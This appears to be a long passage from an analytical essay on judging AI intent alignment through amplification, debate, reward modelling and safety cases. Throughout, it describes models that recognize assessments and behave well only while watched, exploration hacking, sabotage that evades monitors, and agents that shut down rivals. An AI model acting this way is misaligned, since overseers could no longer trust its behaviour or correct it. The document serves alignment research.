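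Random errors are the easier part of the problem. If each copy answers a question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of nine about 98%. Christiano calls this reliability amplification. Voting doesn't help with an input that fools every copy in the same way. Security amplification is meant to address this by limiting what any one copy sees, so that fewer inputs can fool it.

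Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that this protection could remove the knowledge that makes a human overseer worth learning from. A skilled translator uses knowledge that they can't put into words and that comes to mind only when they see a whole sentence, so much of their skill would be useless if they could see only two words at a time. Dai thought people probably rely on similar knowledge to recognize what a user wants and what would take control away from them. An overseer who sees only fragments would then be too literal to notice when a request had a harmful meaning.

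The team could instead learn these things from outside sources, such as books or conversations with people. Dai saw the same dilemma there, because learning from large pieces exposes the system to inputs that could corrupt it, while learning from small pieces loses the information it needs.

In his reply, Christiano distinguished bad motives from lack of skill. Dai had described an AI that makes money for its user by secretly hacking into a bank, unaware that the user would think this was wrong. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a capable system could probably avoid. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the hacking because it knew the user would correct it. He thought corrigibility failures were easier to prevent, because the AI would have to take active steps to avoid correction.

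Christiano also accepted that the way a team splits up a question could introduce a bad aim. Suppose H first asks what the user values, then asks another copy which action is best according to those values. The second copy may treat an imperfect list of values as its goal and the user's corrections as obstacles. He would instead have H ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room for checking with the user. The two questions are so similar that an overseer who saw only part of the exchange could easily choose the wrong one.

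In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Dai's objection and the discussion around it won $5,000. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that limiting what each copy sees might not protect the whole team. Systems of simple parts that exchange messages can often carry out any computation. A malicious input might therefore work like a computer program, with each copy performing one harmless-looking instruction. Saunders added that copies with a narrow view could be worse at noticing such an input.

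The prizes don't mean that Christiano had abandoned the scheme. He had already said it could fail because some parts of human thought may be both too large to learn safely and impossible to divide. His reply to Dai is most convincing for obvious harms, such as disabling an off switch, because even a limited overseer might recognize them. It is much less convincing for the subtle harms that would make an amplified overseer necessary.

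### How distillation can introduce a new motive

Even a perfectly aligned team can train a misaligned model, because the new model learns to produce the team's answers and may do so in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues regarded this difference in method as an advantage in 2018, since solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But it also makes the model harder to evaluate, because even if H approves of every question and answer the team exchanged, that approval doesn't extend to what the new model does internally.

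Imitation could also lose subtle parts of alignment in every round. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* therefore relies mainly on audits. The new model is more capable than one assistant but less capable than the whole team, so in principle the team can follow its reasoning. The team checks a random sample of its work in detail, asks it to justify what it did, and severely penalizes anything subversive.

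Suppose the team audits one task in 100 and detects 90% of the subversion in those tasks. If subverting a task would gain the model 1 point, a penalty of more than about 110 points for getting caught would make subversion lose points on average. Zhu compares the model to someone who could probably get away with tax evasion but is too frightened of the punishment to try.

A model that behaves well just to avoid a penalty would not be intent aligned, and it might behave differently if it knew that nobody would check. Audits could still do more than deter bad behavior, because training changes the model itself and might remove the unwanted motive. But audits can reward honest explanations only if the team can tell which explanations are honest. Zhu calls generating understandable descriptions of a system's thinking a major open problem, and it is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge.

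In a 2022 discussion, Christiano described a version in which the same network does both the planning and the supervising. The supervisor sees the same data as the planner, so the planner shouldn't have an advantage merely because it has learned more about the world. He said this could fail mainly because the evaluations aren't good enough, or because the model earns good evaluations only so that it can pursue its own aims later. Using AI systems to improve the evaluations addresses the first problem but not the second, which is the inner gap.

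### The basin of attraction

The scheme would have little chance if alignment had to survive dozens of rounds without any error. Christiano's main reason for optimism is that errors might correct themselves. He argued that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible over time, and called the range of such systems a "broad basin of attraction". Even a rough picture of what people want would include their wish to find and fix the system's mistakes, so the system would help them do so.

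Suppose each round removes a fifth of a system's error and then adds 5 points of new error. The error levels off just below 25 points, where each round removes about as much as it adds. Without the repairs, it would reach 100 points after 20 rounds. But if a system with more than 20 points of error stops accepting correction, the error passes that limit in the eighth round and keeps growing. The basin, meaning the range of error in which the system still accepts correction, therefore has to be wide compared with the errors each round introduces. Nobody has measured the width of the basin or the size of those errors.

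Critics have questioned what would make a system easier to correct again after it drifts. One compared such a system to a space probe that people can reprogram only by radio. As long as the probe accepts radio instructions, engineers can fix almost any fault in its software. If they upload a change that makes it stop accepting instructions, they can never correct that mistake. The engineers provide the repairs, and the probe has no tendency of its own to become easier to reprogram.

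Another critic pointed out that training would reliably strengthen corrigibility if developers could measure it perfectly, but they can't yet measure an AI's reasons for accepting correction. A system that wants approval might become less careful over time if it found that slightly careless work gets more approval because it is faster.

Christiano also changed his mind about whether a corrigible system is necessarily intent aligned. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* attributes to him the 2018 intuition that it is, but he commented, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)." He still thought that an intent-aligned system would try to be corrigible if its user wanted that, and that corrigibility seemed sufficient for a good outcome. But if corrigibility is the property that passes from round to round, even a completely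 successful induction would show that the last model accepts correction without establishing its motive.

The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes corrigibility more precise. In its method, an agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block changes to its goal at no cost. It then receives that predicted reward even when it accepts the changes, so it gains nothing by resisting them. The method can also extend to any new agents that the agent creates, which the induction requires. The paper tests the method in two gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. The conference version adds tests in which language models received such goals in their prompts.

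These results show that a goal can be corrigible without reducing the agent's performance. The method doesn't replace a check on distillation, because the results don't show that a large model would adopt the goal its developers reward.

### The experiments of 2018

The first experiments on iterated amplification tested whether the cycle could teach a model anything when nobody gave it the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues used five artificial tasks, including finding the shortest route through a network and adding up selected values of a function.

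In one task, the model saw a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to work out where an item would end up after as many as 63 applications of the rule. To apply the rule six times, the overseer asked a copy of the model to apply it three times, then asked a copy to apply it three more times to the result. The model first learned to handle small numbers of applications, then used those answers to learn larger ones.

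A simple program stood in for the human and split up the questions. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the program's choices so that they could consult the program less often. It had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 queries for each task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question and somewhat more training steps, but the model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers.

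This was good evidence that a model can learn from a changing team that includes copies of itself without the process breaking down. The researchers acknowledged that it did not show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. It also gave almost no evidence about alignment, because the overseer was a short program with no wishes for the model to follow or violate, and the model could gain nothing by deceiving it on these tasks.

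### Evidence from newer models

Parts of the cycle now appear in language models. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can solve problems it couldn't solve by answering immediately, which is a simple form of amplification. Training a model to reach the same conclusions without writing out the reasoning is a form of distillation. But when an automatic check can identify the right answer, developers don't need an overseer's judgment, so success on those tasks doesn't test the scheme's main idea.

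Anthropic's auditing agent is a closer comparison. Pooling many runs made it about three times as likely to find another model's hidden objective, so several copies can make a better overseer than one. But the gain came from repeating the search and combining the findings, not from a human dividing the problem into parts. Even with pooling, the agent failed more often than it succeeded.

Evidence about models overseeing their successors is mixed. In "sandwiching" experiments, non-experts work with an AI system to supervise a model on tasks that would otherwise be too hard for them. In a 2025 exchange, one researcher cited a successful sandwiching experiment as evidence that iterated amplification works. He argued that each aligned model could help align a slightly more capable one.

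A researcher at Anthropic agreed that this was the main hope, but said the company still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems. He also worried that the gap in ability between successive models was growing. If each model can complete tasks twice as long as its predecessor, a model that handles 16-hour tasks will eventually have to oversee one that handles 32-hour tasks.

Another participant doubted that this made oversight harder with each generation, since the ratio stays the same. If someone can split a 32-hour task into two 16-hour tasks, and the older model completes each half correctly 50% of the time, it completes the whole task 25% of the time. The Anthropic researcher replied that such a split isn't always possible, and that overseeing a more intelligent system may be one of the tasks that can't be split. The disagreement is therefore about the assumption that the 2018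 experiments did not test.

Chen and colleagues' early test with a Claude Sonnet 5 agent suggests that one model can do a substantial part of the work of aligning another, at least on the type of audit it is optimizing for. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes get sabotage past the company's monitors, so a model may also evade its overseers.

### The verdict under each standard

**Risk of catastrophe over time.** The scheme doesn't meet this standard, because nobody knows the chance of losing alignment in a round. To keep the total risk below 1% over 20 rounds, that chance would have to be below about 0.05%. By the rule of three, supporting such a low rate would take about 6,000 independent rounds without a loss, and a developer would need a reliable way to detect losses. The scheme is easier to justify in a low-stakes setting, where people have time to find a faulty round and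 repeat it. In a high-stakes setting, it might still reduce the risk compared with unaided raters, but the induction doesn't provide the equivalent of a regret bound.

**Verified behavior.** Amplification can improve the tests, because a team of assistants can examine more of a model's work and search for inputs that make it misbehave. But amplification can't replace tests by people or systems outside the series. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, and a sound team would wrongly pass 10% of misaligned models. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 2.4%. If there is also a 10% chance that the team's own assistants are misaligned and would pass any such model, a pass lowers it only to 4.5%. An evaluator should therefore include some auditors that don't descend from the models under test.

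**The training process.** Iterated amplification contributes most here, because it gives developers a reason to expect better feedback on work that people can't check unaided. Evaluators can also examine separate parts of its argument, such as how the team splits its questions, how often audits catch planted faults, and whether corrigibility survives as the model's abilities increase. But the outer gap closes only if the important tasks can be divided into parts that people can judge, and the inner gap reopens whenever distillation produces a new model. A developer who has used the scheme has a better training rationale than one who relied on the same raters without assistants. That rationale still doesn't justify calling the final system intent aligned without independent evidence about what each distilled model is trying to do.

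## Debate and recursive reward modelling measured against the standards

Iterated amplification depends on an overseer who can split a hard question into parts and combine the answers. Two related schemes give people easier tasks. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides which one won. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help a person evaluate finished work. Both let developers reward good work that nobody could check without help, so they mainly address the outer gap between the training signal and what the operator wants.

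### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI agents, which can be copies of the same model:

1. Both agents see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense.

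Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. One agent answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward it. The first agent then says that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent can't find anything else that would change the judge's mind.

The judge sees the agents follow one possible line of argument, not a full comparison of the two places. If both agents are strong, the way that line ends is evidence about how the others would have ended. Similarly, an amateur can estimate which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game.

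The trained model can answer users without a debate, because training has rewarded answers that survive debate. During training, another model can learn to predict the human judge's decisions and replace the judge in most debates.

Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an agent facing a strong opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treated this as a claim to test for each kind of question, and ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the agents chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. With four, it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. But unlike agents that argue in words, these agents couldn't lie about what they showed the judge.

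### What perfect debaters could show

Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

By itself, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI proposes solutions and the judge only checks them, they can handle the larger class NP. For example, it may be hard to find a route that visits every town on a map exactly once, but it is easy to check one. Debate adds an opponent who can object to the solution. The AI's answer now wins only if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still says yes:

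∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate under best play can answer every question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

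In a debate, a weak judge can settle a hard question, such as how many primes there are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but suppose one agent claims 170. It must then say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Its opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the agent splits that half again, and after about ten splits they reach a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

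The opponent in this example has to know which half contains the error. The PSPACE result assumes agents with unlimited computing power, so the opponent would know this.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments with human debaters and human judges. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous word and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. In a debate between AI systems, the opponent could counter this tactic by questioning a saved copy of the debater, which would have no information about which part of the argument was now under discussion.

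The researchers studying debate had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the error because it is in a few steps of a large argument.

Their simplest illustration uses the number RSA-2048, whose prime factors were unknown. A computer can quickly establish that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range and the honest one keeps choosing a part at random, they will almost certainly end at a part that contains no factor, and the judge will find nothing wrong.

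A dishonest debater can build a similar argument about an ordinary question by combining several supporting claims, each of which is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000, so the debater is almost certainly relying on something false without knowing what it is. Barnes and Christiano thought people could do this for all the physics questions they had studied.

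The judge can't reject every long argument in which a debater suspects an error, because a dishonest debater can say the same thing about a sound argument. Some honest arguments in these experiments already had about 30 claims with less than half the argument written out. To favor the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

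*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But the agent has to write out its whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

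*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes the opponent's task. One agent, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. The prover earns more if the estimator's probability was far off in the direction the prover named. It also earns rewards along the way for predicting inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities.

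Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover gets almost no reward, even though the estimator never found the false subclaim.

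The estimator could abuse this by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims of a correct argument. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. A low ρ means small doubts about the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion.

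For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, at least 17 would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, one mistake is enough and ρ is 50. In a proof where all 99 steps must be correct, ρ is 99.

The protocol fails safely when a prover has a correct answer but no stable argument for it. The prover loses, so people miss a true answer rather than accept a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical steps and debate the rest.

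Their guarantee also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every subclaim. It covers the average over many questions, so it allows mistakes on particular ones. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on the extra amount includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

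### Catching a lie by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of these conditions. The prover commits to an answer for every subclaim. If its opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the prover loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

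In the drug example, if the prover is lying about its conclusion, at least 17 of the 66 studies it cites don't support that conclusion. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 26% chance of hitting a false claim, without needing to know which claims are false. If the debate has d rounds, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate increases that chance.

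The table shows this for a three-round debate in which every claim rests on 99 subclaims. Checking the entire bottom level would mean judging 970,299 claims.

| Structure of the argument | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one debate, at least | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority must hold, and 66 do | about 4 | 1 in 59 | about 175 |
| A majority must hold, and 50 do | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 375,000 |
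| All 99 must hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

For the last kind of argument, checking every claim would take less work than debating. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better if it has access only to human judgments and not to how people reach them, so the dependence on stability isn't limited to one design.

Their protocol makes honesty the best strategy for each agent whatever the other does. The guarantee applies to every individual question, which should matter a lot to an evaluator who cares about rare disasters. But the honest prover still has to have the right answers and find a stable argument, and the human judgments at the end have to be right.

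### How recursive reward modelling works

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with a reward model, a neural network that learns from a user's feedback to predict how much the user would like an outcome. The developer trains an agent to score highly on this model while the user continues to give feedback.

This stops working when the user can't evaluate the outcome. So the developer first trains an agent on tasks the user can evaluate, then has it help evaluate a more capable agent. That agent helps evaluate the next one, and so on. The scheme is a form of iterated amplification that uses a learned reward instead of imitation.

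Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops, and the user would score the novel with their help. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants in the same way. For a research paper, an assistant could check whether the researcher agent ran its experiments correctly and reported them accurately.

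Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn what the user wants accurately enough, and that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. They accept that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. Someone who can't tell whether a bridge will hold gains little from an AI that just answers "yes". Requiring the AI to explain its answer gives the user something easier to check.

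The user must also remember to check everything that matters. If none of the assistants looks for plagiarism, the novelist agent may copy other books. One agent could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions, which would be a small debate within the scheme.

The reward model can be wrong as well. In one experiment with Atari games, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's predicted score rose while the agent's real game score collapsed. Continued feedback lets people correct such faults, but only if they notice them. Researchers also don't know whether small mistakes by one assistant lead to larger ones in the next agent. Leike and colleagues would need to limit that growth before they could argue by induction that every agent in the series is aligned.

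Leike and colleagues suggest that people who understand the reward function know whether the agent's intentions match the user's. This goes too far, because the same paper describes a "reward-result gap" between the reward model and the goal the agent seems to pursue. The agent that ran past the coin had a correct reward function. They also define alignment as behavior that accords with the user's intentions, so even complete success by that definition would not show the agent's motive.

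### A safety case based on debate

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, have worked out in more detail what debate would need to show. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a slightly superhuman AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe. It mainly considers the danger that the agent sabotages the research, perhaps by faking results.

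The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and after about 12 hours of work it returns something like a research paper. They then reset the data center. The case for using it rests on four claims.

| Claim | Support | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The game rewards correct answers | Proofs about debate protocols | Human judgments contain few systematic errors, and the important arguments are stable |
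| Training has found the honest strategy | Further training brings little improvement | The model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward |
| Errors stay rare in use | Debate and training continue while the agent works | Developers retrain it often enough, and it can't interfere |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Isolation, resets and repeated checks of each paper | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs can't coordinate |

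**The game rewards correct answers.** To defend this claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every argument and counterargument to its end, which nobody could run in practice. They want to show that the exhaustive debate would usually be right, and that a real debate gives almost the same answers. The proofs concern how closely the two debates' answers match.

Whether the exhaustive debate would reach the right answer depends partly on human judgment. Judges may share a bias that no amount of training averages out. Researchers may also know from long experience that a project is promising without being able to defend that view step by step. Prover-estimator debate also doesn't prevent a prover from using the same term in different senses in different subclaims. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgments to be among the hardest parts of the case. They give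 no evidence that small errors would leave the exhaustive debate's answers unchanged.

**Training has found the honest strategy.** A game can reward honesty without the agents learning to play it well. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a model might know a strong counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning about it. Developers could test for this by continuing to train the estimator while leaving the prover unchanged. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence it wasn't holding back. But Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

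**Errors stay rare in use.** The agent might start behaving differently after its initial training, either because it meets unfamiliar tasks or because it had only pretended to be honest. The developer therefore submits every answer and action to debate and keeps training the agent on the results. This approach makes sense only when the stakes are low.

**The setting tolerates the remaining errors.** Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is the most harmful one available to the agent. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. An average run would contain ten, too few for sabotage. But an agent that makes no errors in 99 runs and 1,000 in the next also has an average error rate of 1%. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, as well as a low average. The worst-case guarantee from Li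 and colleagues could help if the developer can run enough debates and the judges are reliable.

Buhl and colleagues don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticises alignment safety cases in general. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have often used them to justify a system after developing it. For debate, following the engineers' practice would mean measuring judges' errors and the stability of real arguments before anyone builds the research agent.

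### Can weaker judges oversee stronger models?

In much of the experimental work on debate, the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In a common design, two AI systems argue about a question on a passage that they have read and the judge can't see. Debate often improves the judge's accuracy in these experiments, partly because the debaters can reveal relevant parts of the passage. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the benefit had not carried over to experiments where the debaters had little or no extra information. Those experiments are closer to the real problem, in which the judge may have all the facts and still not understand them.

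*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) moves closer to that problem by using tasks whose answers researchers can verify. It compares debate with showing the judge only the answer, and with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. Debate helped weaker judges reward correct work by stronger models. According to the paper, a comparison can make consultancy look worse than it is if the consultant has to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

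An opponent may be less useful when the judge is very weak. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative method in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. It kept GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants and varied the judge. The cooperative method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. This is likely because a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreement than to decide between two sophisticated arguments.

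This result comes from one pair of models, and the researchers left out a second pair because its judges didn't differ significantly in ability. The result still suggests that debate could lose its advantage as the gap in ability widens. Cooperation isn't an obvious replacement, though, because two consultants with the same bad motive could agree on a false answer, whereas debate at least rewards one of them for exposing it.

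*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human judges with weaker AI judges. Some judges began with sound views and others with mistaken ones, so the researchers could see whether debate corrected errors or created them. People corrected their judgments, but the results for AI judges were mixed, perhaps partly because the gap between debater and judge was narrow for some of the models. If the difference between human and AI judges holds up, it is a problem for any plan in which AI models replace human judges during training, including the safety case.

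*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. The study treats oversight as a game and measures ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another. It covers a chain of oversight in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model in the next step. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the three other games. All four rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

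Debate did much better than the alternatives, but the overseer still succeeded only 51.7% of the time. That figure comes from a mathematical model fitted to results in particular games, so an evaluator can't use it as the success rate for a real system. The results are a good reason to measure oversight at several gaps in ability, including the gap that will exist in deployment, because success with a slightly weaker overseer may reveal little about how a much weaker one would do.

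### What each scheme would establish

Neither debate nor recursive reward modelling can currently show that the risk of catastrophe is low enough for high-stakes use. If a system made 100 million decisions a year, a 1% error rate would mean a million errors. Recursive reward modelling doesn't even provide an error rate, because nobody knows how mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next.

The protocol from Li and colleagues could in theory do much better. For the most stable argument in the table, about 1,500 debates would reduce the chance of missing a lie to one in 100 billion, which is the limit per decision for a 1% risk over a billion decisions. But repetition reduces only the errors caused by randomness in the search. If people misjudge the same claim every time, 1,500 debates will give the same wrong result. A one-in-a-million chance of such an error would be 100,000 times the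 limit.

Both schemes offer better ways to judge how a model behaves in tests. A debater can search another model's work for flaws, and a trained assistant can summarize long records for a human evaluator. Debate has an advantage when the assistant may be untrustworthy, because an opposing debater is rewarded for exposing misleading claims. Neither scheme stops a model from recognizing a test. As with amplification, some of the opponents and assistants should come from outside the series of models under test.

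Debate provides the most precise training rationale. Its supporters can prove that correct answers are the best strategy under stated conditions, and researchers can check separately whether those conditions hold. Recursive reward modelling gives developers a reason to expect better feedback, but no comparable proofs. Neither scheme closes the inner gap between the training objective and the model's own goals, and the proofs about debate apply equally to a model that is trying to help its operator and one that is only trying to win.

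### From honest answers to aligned action

Honest answers would still be very valuable. Barnes and Christiano argue that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should tell people what those consequences are. A model that deliberately causes harm has to foresee the harm. If people could learn everything the model knew, they could reject the plan and train the model not to propose similar ones.

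This works only if people ask the right questions. An agent may answer every question about a software update correctly and still install a backdoor that nobody asked about. Buhl and colleagues partly address this by having debates cover actions as well as answers, for instance whether an action is the right next step. They also use "honesty" to mean giving correct answers, which an agent can do without wanting to inform the operator.

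Buhl and colleagues think that a proof of a very low error rate should give people significant confidence in something close to full intent alignment. That seems too optimistic while a desire to win could plausibly explain the same answers. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, whose goal was high scores, also appeared aligned where it detected no grader. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem.

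The difficulty remains even if every answer is correct. Suppose a research agent has to choose between two equally promising experiments, and makes 100 such choices in a year. Each time, it picks the one less likely to improve the tools people use to monitor AI systems. Whenever debaters argue about whether the chosen experiment is a good next step, the correct answer is yes. An evaluator could detect the sabotage only by examining the pattern across all 100 choices.

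## Reaching a verdict on one system

None of the methods so far can establish by itself that a system is intent aligned, so anyone who has to approve or reject a system must combine them. Evaluators should decide what counts as a failure before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to explain away an awkward result.

Suppose a company that designs batteries is considering an AI research assistant that would read papers, analyze data from battery tests and propose experiments. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

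### Settling the terms before any tests

The company first names the operator and writes down what it wants. Here the operator is the company itself, and its research director has the final say when scientists disagree. The director wants accurate results, including disappointing ones, and wants to know about any shortcut the assistant takes.

Next, the company lists the uses the verdict will cover. The assistant will run on an isolated server, it won't control laboratory equipment, and a scientist must approve each experiment. The company also specifies the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and how many copies will work together.

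The number of copies matters because well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group. Großmann cites work by Shen and colleagues showing that organizations of AI agents can achieve their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. *Mythos 5 "Stops at Nothing," "Deceives Humans," "Eliminates Rivals"* (ITmedia, 2026) describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent, which nobody could have observed by testing one agent alone.

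A short list of uses also makes a verdict easier to reach. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations can't in general certify that a system is aligned over an unlimited range of inputs. This is a worst-case result, and Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

The company then chooses a period of one year and sets two limits:

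- The risk that the assistant knowingly causes serious harm that the company would object to, such as by falsifying a fire-safety result, must be below 0.2% for the year.
- The company will call the assistant intent aligned only if the chance that it is misaligned is below 5%.

It needs both because a misaligned assistant might be safe enough behind good safeguards.

Finally, the company writes down what would count against the assistant. In one test, a data set contains an error that makes a new battery look better than it is. If the assistant finds the error and leaves it out of its report, it fails, because it concealed something the director had asked to know. If it misses the error, that may be an honest mistake, so an evaluator points out the error and later gives the assistant a similar task. The company also agrees not to reuse any of these tests after training the assistant on them.

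### Three lines of evidence

The evaluator starts with a 20% chance that the assistant is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4. One team gives the assistant realistic tasks from old projects, with opportunities to cheat. Auditors examine its chain of thought and activations while it works. Another team reviews the developer's records of how the assistant behaved in training. Nobody finds anything wrong.

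The evaluator estimates from trials on planted models that half of misaligned systems would pass any one of these checks. Suppose, for simplicity, that aligned systems always pass. If the checks are independent, each pass halves the odds of misalignment, so three passes lower them from 1:4 to 1:32. The chance of misalignment is then 1 in 33, or about 3%, and the company could call the assistant intent aligned.

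But a misaligned assistant might pass all three checks by recognizing when it is being watched. If it recognizes the assessment, it can do honest work until the assessment ends. The auditors then find no deception in its activations, because it isn't deceiving anyone at the time. If it also recognized that people were monitoring its training, the training records will show no sign of misalignment either.

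Suppose half of misaligned systems recognize all three checks and pass them, and the other half fail all three. Passing any one check still halves the odds of misalignment, but passing the other two then adds no evidence, so the chance stays at 11%.

The table shows cases between these extremes. In every row, each check halves the odds when used alone.

| Misaligned systems that can pass every check | Chance of misalignment after one check | After two | After three |
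|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 11% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

If 20% of misaligned systems can pass every such check, the chance of misalignment never falls below 4.8%, even after a hundred checks.

The chance of misalignment could be even higher if the planted models weren't representative of the assistant. If they couldn't recognize an assessment but the assistant always can, the three clean results provide no evidence that it is aligned, and the chance of misalignment is still 20%.

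### Checking whether the evidence could fail together

The evaluator can list what would make each line of evidence wrong and look for causes that appear more than once. For example, the system might recognize that it is being assessed, or a single AI model might grade all the results and could make the same mistake each time.

Descriptions of the company's tests may also have leaked into the assistant's training data. In an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, cited by Großmann, models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after extra training on texts that described evaluation procedures. A leak would therefore make the assistant's good behavior in the company's tests less convincing, along with anything the auditors learned by watching it take them.

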